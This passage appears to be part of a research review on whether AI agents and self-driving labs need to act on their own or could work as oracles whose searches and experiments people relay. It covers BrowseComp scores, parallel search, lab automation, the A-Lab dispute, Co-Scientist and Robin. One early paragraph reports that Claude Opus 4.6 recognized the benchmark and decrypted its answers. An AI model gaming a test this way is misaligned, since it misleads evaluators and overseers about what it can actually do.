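Scores have risen quickly. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites 54.9% for GPT-5, a 2025 model, at its high reasoning setting. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for the model of that name, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Several agents working together can score slightly higher than one. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists 92.2% for four parallel GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and R&D World (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3%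 as a team.

An agent can reach a correct answer without following the clues. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers have leaked onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent can find them by chance. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted the answers.

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists three newer tests. BrowseComp-ZH extends BrowseComp to Chinese, BrowseComp-Plus separates a model's reasoning from the quality of its search engine, and WideSearch tests large-scale information gathering.

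The number of searches per question varies widely. GPT-5 averaged 46 turns on BrowseComp when Lin and colleagues allowed it up to 100. Each turn was one round of the loop, with one search or page. The Steel.dev leaderboard lists AREX-2, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, at 84.0% with a limit of 1,500 turns.

### What extra turns add

OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* gives the clearest measurements of how much the number of turns matters. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many AI models, kept each model the same and changed how many turns it could take. These are the percentages of correct answers with one search provider, from a snapshot of November 2026:

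| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7% | 57.0% | 74.0% |

A model limited to one turn can still send several searches, but it has to write all the queries before it sees any results. In OpenRouter's one-turn run of the Plastic Man question, the model made two broad searches, found many possible characters and stopped without giving an answer.

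OpenRouter tried an even more rigid arrangement, in which software ran one search for each question before Opus 5 started work. Opus 5 then answered 11% or 12% of the questions correctly, depending on the search engine. It used a lower reasoning setting in these runs, which may explain part of the drop.

These figures also indicate how much lower an oracle would score if the person relaying its searches stopped early, because nobody would run the remaining searches. By the equivalence argument, Opus 5 should still score about 89% if a person faithfully relayed all the searches it made in up to 25 turns. The score would be closer to 66% if the person relayed only five turns, and about 36% with a single list of queries.

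However, a model with 25 turns can also make more searches in total, so some of its advantage may come from the number of searches rather than from seeing earlier results. Separating the two effects requires giving a sequential searcher and a parallel one the same number of searches.

### Parallel searches with the same budget

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CHART*, made this comparison at Amazon. They trained two copies of the same 30-billion-parameter model, each with a limit of 25 searches per question. One copy ran one search per turn for up to 25 turns, and the other ran up to five per turn for up to five turns. The sequential copy answered 47.3% of 150 questions correctly, averaging 10.9 searches in 10.9 turns. The parallel copy answered 51.3% correctly, averaging 10.5 searches in 2.5 turns.

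The four-point difference amounts to six questions, which could easily be chance. But the parallel copy used less than a quarter as many turns with no sign of lower accuracy. An oracle that searched this way would wait for a person two or three times per question instead of 11.

BrowseComp questions need longer chains of searches. Lin and colleagues, at Salesforce, tested GPT-5 on 100 of them, varying the limit on turns and the number of calls per turn. A call is either a search or a request to read a page. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of turns in brackets.

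| Calls per turn | Limit of 10 turns | Limit of 25 turns | Limit of 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% (9.7) | 55% (20.3) | 66% (45.7) |
| 3 | 48% (9.2) | 68% (16.0) | 68% (23.8) |
| 8 | 56% (10.0) | 67% (13.4) | 63% (15.2) |

With three calls per turn, GPT-5 did as well in 16 turns as it did in 46 turns with one call each. The total number of calls was similar, about 45 to 60 with three per turn and 45 with one. Making eight calls per turn roughly doubled the total but saved fewer than three more turns. With a limit of ten turns, eight calls per turn raised the score from 44% to 56%, about half of what the one-call agent gained from having up to 100 turns.

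On tasks such as exploring a branching tree, parallel searching can't in principle beat the best sequential strategy with the same total budget. *Failing to Explore* (2026) points out that a single searcher can run every query the parallel searchers would have run, one after another. If a parallel agent does better in practice, the sequential one must have used its searches poorly.

Lin and colleagues read the agents' work to find out how. On a question about tuition at Virginia Tech, the program that read web pages failed to load a document, and its summarizing model produced a made-up answer. The one-call agent accepted it. The parallel agent had requested the information several times and received conflicting answers, so it searched again and found the right figure. In another case, the parallel agent compared several sources for a United Nations statistic and chose an official yearbook,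 while the one-call agent relied on a single database and gave the wrong figure.

They also tried changing the number of calls per turn during a task. Starting with three and falling to one scored six points higher than staying at three, and starting with one and rising to three did worst. This is consistent with the lighthouse example, where broad searches are most useful before the agent has settled on a name. With only 100 questions, though, a six-point difference is weak evidence.

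*Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) argues against dividing a topic into subtopics at the start and researching them all at once. Its agent revises the plan as it goes, and it scored higher than several commercial systems on a test of research reports. Those systems differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the revisions helped. It also doesn't conflict with the results from Amazon and Salesforce, because those parallel agents still read each batch of results before choosing the next searches. Together, the experiments suggest that an agent can give up many of its turns with little loss in performance, as long as it keeps enough of them for searches that depend on earlier results.

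### Where depth stops helping

Longer searches eventually add little. In Lin and colleagues' test, the one-call agent's score rose from 66% with a limit of 100 turns to 70% with 150, then fell to 67% with 300. With only 100 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. The average number of turns rose only from 46 to 55, so the agent usually stopped long before the higher limits.

A long search can also be a sign that the agent is failing. *DeepDive* (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each question eight times, and found that attempts with fewer tool calls were right more often. Choosing the answer from the shortest attempt raised accuracy from 12.0% to 24.8%. Harder questions needing longer searches can't explain this result, because it compares attempts at the same question. More likely, the model keeps searching when it hasn't found a convincing answer.

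*TreeSeeker* (2026) attributes this partly to premature commitment, in which an agent keeps building on weak early evidence when it should go back and try something else. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) tries to prevent this by starting a separate search for each of several hypotheses. The searches run without seeing each other's results, so one promising early lead can't keep the agent from pursuing the others. Each search returns a summary of the evidence for and against its hypothesis. The method also suits an oracle, since a person could relay one query from every search at the same time.

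How much long searches help depends on how much of the answer is missing from the model's memory. Some hard questions need few searches or none. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to R&D World, so an oracle that never searched would have lost only 5.5 points. But on BrowseComp, GPT-5 answered only 8% correctly without tools.

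### Training models to search for longer

Developers train many search agents in three stages, judging from the descriptions in *FALCA* (2026). They first generate difficult questions, often by working backward from an answer. They then train the model to imitate successful searches. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model runs its own searches and training makes the successful choices more likely.

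In Zhang and colleagues' version of the last stage, the model attempts each question 16 times. Another model judges each final answer, and training favors the choices made in attempts that did better than the rest of the group. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the untrained model sometimes answered correctly, but in no more than 60% of attempts.

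Long searches are harder to learn from because a single right-or-wrong verdict at the end doesn't show which of 60 turns found the crucial fact and which wasted a search. *TRACE* (2026) addresses this by estimating how much each turn contributed and rewarding turns separately. Long searches can also exceed the text a model can take in at once. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) describes DeepMiner, an agent that manages its available text as it searches. Reinforcement learning raised its BrowseComp score from 22% to 33.5%, and the score kept rising as the limit on calls increased to 100. In *DeepDive*, reinforcement learning clearly helped once the model could make 16 or more calls.

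Training can also teach a model to search in batches, but this behavior may depend on the wording of its instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with one set of instructions, and it ran parallel searches in 91% of turns under that set. Under other instructions, it did so in 45% of turns when they asked for parallel searches and 2% when they didn't. Rotating through many sets of instructions during training raised the rate to 89% on new instructions that never asked for parallel searches. Developers of an oracle would want this behavior to be reliable, because each unnecessary turn makes a person wait for another set of results.

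Having people relay searches would be impractical during this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues' runs had 200 steps with 512 attempts each, or 102,400 attempts. At ten searches per attempt and one minute per search, relaying the roughly one million searches would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Developers could train the model with automatic searches, or in a simulated search environment, and deploy it as an oracle afterward. It would then have the practiced strategy that the equivalence argument requires.

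### A person copying the searches

In the time model, relaying a search takes one minute, so relaying a hundred takes 100 minutes. In Lin and colleagues' test, a GPT-5 agent that made one call at a time took about 25 minutes per question and reached 66% accuracy. Relaying its roughly 45 calls would add about 45 minutes per question, making the job almost three times as long.

The newer systems are faster, so the same delay matters more. Opus 5 took an average of 1.9 minutes per question with OpenRouter's 25-turn limit. If it used all 25 turns and a person spent a minute copying for each, the question would take about 27 minutes, or 14 times as long. At that rate, AREX-2's limit of 1,500 turns would allow 25 hours of copying on a single question.

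Letting an AI act on its own probably matters more in web research than in any field where experiments take hours or days. A search finishes in seconds, the next one often depends on its results, and a hard question can require dozens. A person who ran the searches for the AI would add little to the result, since copying a search page takes no manual skill. The main reason to keep someone involved would be to check what the AI is doing, because browsing can have side effects.

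Batches save the person time only if they don't handle every search separately. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the parallel model made almost as many searches as the sequential one, so copying them at one per minute would take 10.5 minutes instead of 10.9. If the person approved each batch as a whole and a script ran it, a typical question would need only two or three approvals.

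## Laboratories: experiments run by people and experiments run by machines

Carrying out an experiment that an AI recommends takes a person far more skill and time than copying a web search, so giving the physical work to machines changes more than how long the AI waits for results. Self-driving laboratories automate the physical work and also let software choose the experiments. Claims about how much these laboratories speed up research often combine the gain from faster work with the gain from better choices.

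### What a self-driving laboratory does

A self-driving laboratory repeats the loop of choosing, running, reporting and updating. The cycle in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds two steps, both of which an oracle could do. Software has to turn each choice into instructions for the equipment and analyze the measurements before it can learn from them.

Almost all self-driving laboratories select experiments by Bayesian optimization. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the outcome of each untried combination of settings and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A scoring rule then picks the next combination, such as the one with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. A combination with a mediocre prediction can still be chosen if that prediction is very uncertain.

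*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways for self-driving laboratories to improve: run more experiments per unit of time, get more information from each one, and convert data into knowledge more efficiently. Robots mainly increase the number of experiments, while choosing experiments well makes each one more informative. Suppose that reaching a target takes 120 experiments chosen at random or 20 chosen by an algorithm, and that people can run 10 a week and a robot can run 50.

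| Who runs the experiments | Random choice | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Robot | 2.4 weeks | 3 days |

Software that only recommends experiments cuts the time people take from 12 weeks to two. Reducing the time to three days requires a robot, though a person could still approve each experiment before the robot runs it.

### The acceleration factor

The standard measure of better choice is the acceleration factor. It compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result:

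acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed by the new method.

In the example, it is 120/20, or 6. This is also the median that Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, found in a review of published comparisons, where the factors ranged from 1.3 to 100. The review lists 33 factors from three kinds of study:

| Source of the results | Number of factors | Median factor |
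|---|---|---|
| New physical experiments | 7 | 18 |
| Replays of earlier experimental data | 19 | 5 |
| Computer models | 7 | 7.4 |

In a replay, the algorithm names an experiment and a program looks up its result in a table of past measurements. So in 26 of the 33 comparisons, no laboratory equipment ran the experiments the algorithm chose, and the algorithm worked much like an oracle. The higher median for physical experiments is based on only seven factors, and two of them, 18 and 56, come from the same study of impact-resistant structures, which compared the algorithm with a grid of evenly spaced designs. The factor is 18 if the target is the grid's best result and 56 if it is the algorithm's best result.

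Random sampling is the reference method for 19 of the 33 factors. It is easy to repeat, but it uses neither earlier results nor prior knowledge, and few scientists work that way. Only one factor comes from comparing a learning algorithm with human choice. In that study, a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, a factor of 1.3. Choosing a single setting is easy for people, so the gap could be wider in harder searches.

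Adesiji and colleagues also describe a harder contest, in which 50 expert chemists and an optimizer searched existing data for the conditions that gave a reaction the highest yield. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimizer's average yield passed theirs by the fifteenth. The optimizer found the best conditions in the data within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists did. So algorithms can beat experts, but a factor of 6 over random choice overstates what a competent laboratory would gain from using one.

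The acceleration factor counts experiments, so people who follow the algorithm's recommendations can achieve it too. They can often run the required number by hand. Adesiji and colleagues found that the algorithm's lead over random sampling peaks at about ten to 20 experiments per adjustable setting. With four settings, that is 40 to 80 experiments, or four to eight working days at ten a day. But the factor doesn't measure how many rounds the experiments take. A laboratory could run 120 random experiments at once, whereas 20 chosen ones might need 20 rounds.

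### GPT-5 with human hands

In one biology study, people did all the physical work for a language model. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the study, done with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 tried to improve molecular cloning, in which researchers join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria to be copied. Success was measured by the number of correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA.

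For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations per round. Scientists carried them out, counted the resulting bacterial colonies and uploaded the data, and GPT-5 received the best results before proposing the next round. The prompts stayed the same, and the scientists gave no scientific advice beyond answering clarifying questions, though they postponed reactions that needed ingredients the laboratory didn't have. They tested 44 reactions over five rounds, each of which took one to two days.

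The final procedure produced 79 times as many clones as the standard one. Feedback can account for only a small part of this gain. The best joining method from the five rounds improved efficiency 2.6-fold, while a separate change to the step that puts DNA into the bacteria improved it 36-fold. GPT-5 proposed that change in a single batch of 13, written without seeing any results, so an oracle that could send only one list would have found it too.

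Even the 2.6-fold gain might not have required feedback. The winning reaction came from the fifth round, but nobody compared the five rounds with a single list of 44 reactions. The scientists measured each reaction only once in the initial tests, and many of the best did less well when repeated. The final figures are more reliable because they come from three independent repeats. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, OpenAI's Miles Wang calls the result a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough".

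The same project also compared a robot with human scientists. A language model translated written instructions into robot actions, a camera system located the equipment, and a planning program worked out the movements. The robot and the scientists each ran the standard procedure and the best modified one from the first round. The modified procedure produced 2.39 times as many colonies as the standard one when the scientists ran it and 2.13 times as many when the robot did, so GPT-5 could have learned from either result that the change helped.

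But the robot produced about a tenth as many colonies overall, and smaller counts are noisier. If only chance affects the count, a plate that averages 400 colonies varies by about 5%, and one that averages 40 varies by about 16%. The robot would need about ten plates to match the precision of one plate prepared by a person. A doubling would still be obvious in the robot's results, but a 10% improvement could easily go unnoticed. On this task, an agent with its own robot would have learned less from each experiment than an oracle with skilled helpers.

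### GPT-5 with a robotic laboratory

OpenAI's later study with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used machines for most of the physical work. GPT-5 looked for cheaper mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. It filled in designs for plates with 384 small wells, normally testing 78 mixtures four times each. A program rejected designs that the equipment couldn't run. The laboratory's machines then dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates (usually for 20 hours), and measured how much fluorescent protein each well had made.

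After six rounds in six months, Smith and colleagues had reached a cost of $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the previous best of $698, with 27% more protein per liter. Their paper gives these figures for each round:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | More ingredients |
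| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, analysis tools, fuller data, better materials |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar approach to round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | New scoring of GPT-5's designs |

The plates add up to 480, which matches the paper's total for the six rounds. The mixtures add up to 28,008, but the paper gives 29,527. Buntz's news article *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) both give larger totals of 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. The paper's closing discussion gives the same figures as totals for everything run in the six months. They may include test plates and repeats outside the six rounds, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

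People did more of the work than the word "autonomously" suggests. They prepared the cell extracts and chemical stocks, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the protocols that controlled the equipment. After GPT-5 noted large differences between repeats of the same mixture in round 0, Ginkgo's staff tested the stocks by hand and reformulated several, which made the results much more consistent. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 requested. The $422 figure comes from reactions in small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the plates, and the paper describes its tube tests as manual.

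Costs fell and yields rose sharply in round 3, but several things had changed at once. GPT-5 had gained internet access, a computer for analyzing data, and the paper that described the previous record. It also received a fuller account of each experiment, including batch numbers, errors in dispensing liquids, and actual incubation times, which could differ from the planned 20 hours. Ginkgo's staff had also switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract. The study can't separate the effects of these changes. But an oracle could have benefited from all of them, because people supplied the materials and the rest was information.

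*How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, offers another explanation. It credits the record to running experiments 24 hours a day and sharing data across a hundred parallel hypotheses, not to being smarter than scientists. Kelly has an interest in this explanation because Ginkgo sells automated laboratory services. The round-by-round figures only partly support it. Round 3 used a third as many plates as round 0 but brought a large improvement. The earlier plates may still have helped, because GPT-5 could draw on their results.

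### What the two studies can and can't show together

| | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | People | Mostly machines |
| Rounds | 5 | 6 |
| Reactions or mixtures tested | 44 | About 28,000 to 29,500 |
| Typical cycle or incubation | 1–2 days | 20 hours |
| Result of repeated rounds | 2.6-fold efficiency | 40% lower cost |

The last row doesn't show which arrangement worked better. One result is a 2.6-fold improvement over a commercial cloning kit, and the other is a 40% saving over a record that other researchers had already worked hard to set, so the two can't be compared directly. The studies also differed in their materials and in the information and tools GPT-5 had. Neither reports a run with shuffled or withheld results, so neither shows how much GPT-5 learned from feedback.

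The comparison is more informative about scale. The robotic laboratory tested more than 600 times as many mixtures in almost the same number of rounds. At Red Queen Bio's pace of about nine reactions per cycle, testing 28,000 mixtures would take over 3,000 cycles, or at least eight years. People could go faster with equipment that fills many wells at once, but they would still struggle to match the machines.

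This advantage comes from automation and doesn't depend on execution autonomy. GPT-5 filled in plate designs and never controlled the robots directly. If someone at Ginkgo had taken a full day each round to approve the designs and pass on the results, the project would have taken six days longer, or about 3%. An oracle whose users have a robotic laboratory could therefore keep nearly all the gain in volume.

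### The A-Lab dispute

Both GPT-5 studies used simple measurements to judge success. When results are harder to interpret, a closed loop can go wrong without anyone noticing. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab, a Berkeley-based team's system for making inorganic powders. Its software proposed up to five recipes for each target material, based on published recipes for similar materials. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients and took X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Software then judged from each pattern whether the target had formed. If no recipe turned more than half the sample into the target, an active-learning program proposed others.

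The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined those materials and two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They argued that in many cases known compounds explained the diffraction pattern better. They thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials, in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The A-Lab's targets came from calculations that gave each element its own positions, so a known disordered material could be mistaken for a new ordered one. Leeman and colleagues judged automated analysis of such diffraction patterns "not yet reliable".

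In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team published *Author Correction*, which explains that "novel" meant new to the platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the software's training data, then checked the diffraction patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The corrected title says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

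The correction supports the A-Lab's ability to make most of its targets but doesn't restore the claim of discovery. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. That is reasonable for a test of recipes, but it leaves much of the objection about novelty unanswered.

If an agent's software misreads a pattern as showing that the target has been made, the agent stops looking for a better recipe. An oracle that analyzed the same files with the same software would make the same mistake, so a human relay helps only if the person examines the pattern and reports any doubts.

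The corrected figures also show that few of the A-Lab's successes depended on its active-learning loop. Of the 36 confirmed materials, 30 came from the initial recipes based on the literature. An oracle could have provided those recipes in one round for people or robots to try. Active learning produced the other six, for which the initial recipes had failed completely. People then made two more by regrinding failed samples and heating them to higher temperatures, steps the active-learning program could not choose.

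### Closed loops in 2026

Later systems control more equipment and can recover from more of their own mistakes. AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, coordinates more than 20 types of instrument. According to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report, it stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA and recovered the data exactly. This took 11,382 equipment operations over 203.5 hours, about one a minute. People mainly cleared waste and restocked supplies when the system prompted them.

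AutoDNA also optimized a method for making DNA, reaching an average yield of 97.8% per step, which equaled the published results of human experts. Its clearest gain was speed, since running experiments concurrently cut their total time to about a third. Requiring a person to carry out or approve each of the 11,382 operations would remove most of that gain, but requiring approval only for the overall plan would not.

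La Agente Óptima, a system in which a language model sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization, needed far fewer experiments. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, report that it raised a chemical reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. It cost less and used much less starting material than a campaign that people directed. It ran fewer than five experiments a day, which people could have relayed without much trouble, and a technician did have to certify the layout of the vials before the chemistry could begin. In a separate test of how liquid drops spread on a surface, the system found and corrected a measurement failure partway through. It still narrowly missed its target, concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach it, and recommended changing the formula.

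A language model can choose experiments faster than human experts but get worse results. Möller and colleagues cite a search for catalysts in which human experts spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while a language model spent about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast. With the same number of experiments, the experts found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model. The model had concentrated on a narrow set of formulas and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. An oracle would also save most of those hours of reasoning, but its search would be just as narrow.

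In a smaller study, an agent chose which samples to measure on a chemical analyzer, within limits that people had set. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) reports that in a replay of stored data, the agent measured the best sample on about its seventh attempt, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, an acceleration factor of about 2. Because the results were already on file, an oracle that only recommended measurements would have achieved the same speedup.

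Google's research prototype caught the kind of error that misled the A-Lab. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes the prototype, an agent that designed molecules and tested them with a liquid-handling robot. While working on myoglobin, a muscle protein, the agent seemed to have found a better molecule, but control experiments showed that the molecule didn't really recognize its target. The agent then changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. Google's researchers still check the molecular sequences, review the plans and supervise the robot.

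Other laboratories are also using AI to both choose and run experiments. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast with minimal human intervention. The system builds on Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery. The title of a *Scientific American* article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026), suggests that people are still needed in ways that announcements can hide.

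### The missing comparison

None of these studies has people run the same system's experiments in some campaigns and robots run them in others. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) comes close, but it compares ways of choosing experiments instead. A robot mixed dyes to match a target color while either a language model or Bayesian optimization picked each mixture, and the language model needed fewer attempts. The Red Queen Bio robot test did compare people with a robot, but it covered only two fixed procedures and didn't use the results to choose further experiments.

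A direct test would keep the model, prompts, materials and number of experiments the same, and compare four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who runs the experiment | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Robot | Complete instrument files |
| Approved loop | Robot, after a person agrees | Complete instrument files |
| Manual work | Person | Complete instrument files |
| Manual work with summaries | Person | The person's written report |

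Comparing the closed and approved loops would show how much asking permission hinders learning. Comparing the approved loop with manual work would show whether people produce better or worse data than machines, and comparing the two manual arrangements would show how much information a summary loses. Researchers would have to repeat each arrangement several times because luck affects any single search. They would also have to record progress both per experiment and per day.

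If the equivalence argument holds, the closed loop and manual work with complete files should reach the target after about the same number of experiments, but the closed loop should take less time. If manual work took more experiments, people probably changed the procedure or lacked know-how that the programmers had built into the robot. If it took fewer, human skill improved the data, as the colony counts at Red Queen Bio suggest it might.

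The dye experiment would be an inexpensive place to start. Its six campaigns of 48 mixtures took just over 24 hours in total, or about five minutes per mixture, so a person with a pipette could probably repeat a campaign in a day or two. But mixing dyes takes little skill, so the test would also have to include something like cloning, where how a person handles the cells can change the result.

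## AI systems that propose hypotheses for scientists to test

In most of the laboratory studies so far, people set the goal and supplied the ingredients, and software searched for the best combination. Some newer systems start earlier, by proposing what might cause a disease or which drug might treat it. They search the literature themselves, but scientists decide which proposals to test and usually run the experiments, so these systems are the closest thing to a scientific oracle now in use.

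### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a group of language-model programs built on Google's Gemini. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and the programs then work through a cycle that Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe:

1. One program searches the literature, stages debates between simulated scientists, and writes a first set of hypotheses.
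2. Another acts as a peer reviewer, looking for errors and for earlier work that already contains the idea.
3. A third runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs, with a simulated debate to help decide each match.
4. A fourth combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the cycle repeats.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A win raises a hypothesis's rating, and an unexpected win raises it more. Under the usual chess formula, a hypothesis rated A should beat one rated B with probability

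1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a rating of 1,400 should beat one of 1,200 about 76% of the time. Across 203 research goals, ratings rose as Co-Scientist spent longer on each goal. But the system judges its own matches, so this shows only that it preferred its later hypotheses. Experts also compared its proposals with those of three general-purpose models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give each system 2.5.

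*HypoEvolve* (2026) provides better evidence for revision. It describes a similar system that generates new hypotheses from its best existing ones. The system proposed drugs for 34 types of cancer, and its developers scored the proposals against outside databases. On a measure of how selectively cancer cells depend on a drug's target, it averaged 0.171, compared with 0.039 for hypotheses written in a single pass. The revision happens entirely inside the computer, so an oracle can repeat it any number of times without waiting for anyone.

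### Co-Scientist in the laboratory

The main laboratory test of Co-Scientist was on acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed its 30 top-ranked proposals for reusing existing drugs and picked five to test on cells. Three inhibited the leukemia cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukemia patients who had been through many other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to new patients instead, but a test on cells can't show whether that would work.

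Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive line of leukemia cells and at 180 nanomolar in a comparison line of non-leukemia cells. But KIRA6 was weaker against two of the other three leukemia lines than against the comparison cells, halving their growth at 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that it may work best on the most primitive leukemia cells. The two failed drugs had little effect on the line where KIRA6 was weakest.

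Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one line of leukemia cells, five of them had a greater effect than the drugs' separate effects would predict. Three did in a second line, including two of those five. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts chose three of its proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown livers.

The best-known result involved no new experiment. Microbiologists had discovered how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published their work. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their confirmed finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. This is strong evidence that the system can produce a good explanation, although the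 microbiologists chose a question they knew had an answer.

### Robin's round of feedback

FutureHouse, a research organization, built Robin to learn from experiments as well as papers. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease with a laboratory test for each, and had a language model compare them in pairs. The top-ranked strategy was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on this strategy, proposed 30 existing treatments, and ranked them the same way.

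Scientists tested the top five. They turned Robin's outline into a working procedure and replaced the debris it had suggested with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. They uploaded the measurements, and Robin's analysis program found that Y-27632, a drug that blocks the enzyme ROCK, made the cells take up more beads. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the scientists tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan has already approved for glaucoma. Robin also suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and those measurements pointed to a possible new drug target.

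Robin's analysis program estimated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, but when people analyzed the data, they found a 1.75-fold increase. Although both analyses support the choice of ripasudil, the gap shows the risk of letting a system interpret its own results. An agent that relied on the larger figure could waste later experiments on an effect much smaller than estimated.

The feedback probably helped, since one ROCK blocker led to a better one. But the study had no comparison group in which people tested ten more drugs from the original list, or in which Robin proposed ten more without seeing any results. A larger first round with several drugs of each type might also have found ripasudil.

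*Nature* published the Robin and Co-Scientist papers on the same day in May 2026. The published version of the Robin paper, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), adds tests in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second successful drug, KL001. These further results come from Robin's developers and are not an independent replication. Nature Asia reports that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

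### Proteins designed in one batch

The Virtual Lab organizes language models like a research group, with a principal investigator, specialists in fields such as immunology, and a critic that looks for mistakes. Its task was to modify nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the work, describes how the models built a pipeline from existing programs. One program evaluated mutations to four known nanobodies, a second predicted how the altered versions would fit the virus, and a third refined the predictions. The pipeline produced 92 designs. In laboratory tests at the end, two stood out because they attached to recent variants that the original nanobodies had missed.

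In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding across five targets. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to fit each target. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates, and the protein company Onava tested them. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate studies.

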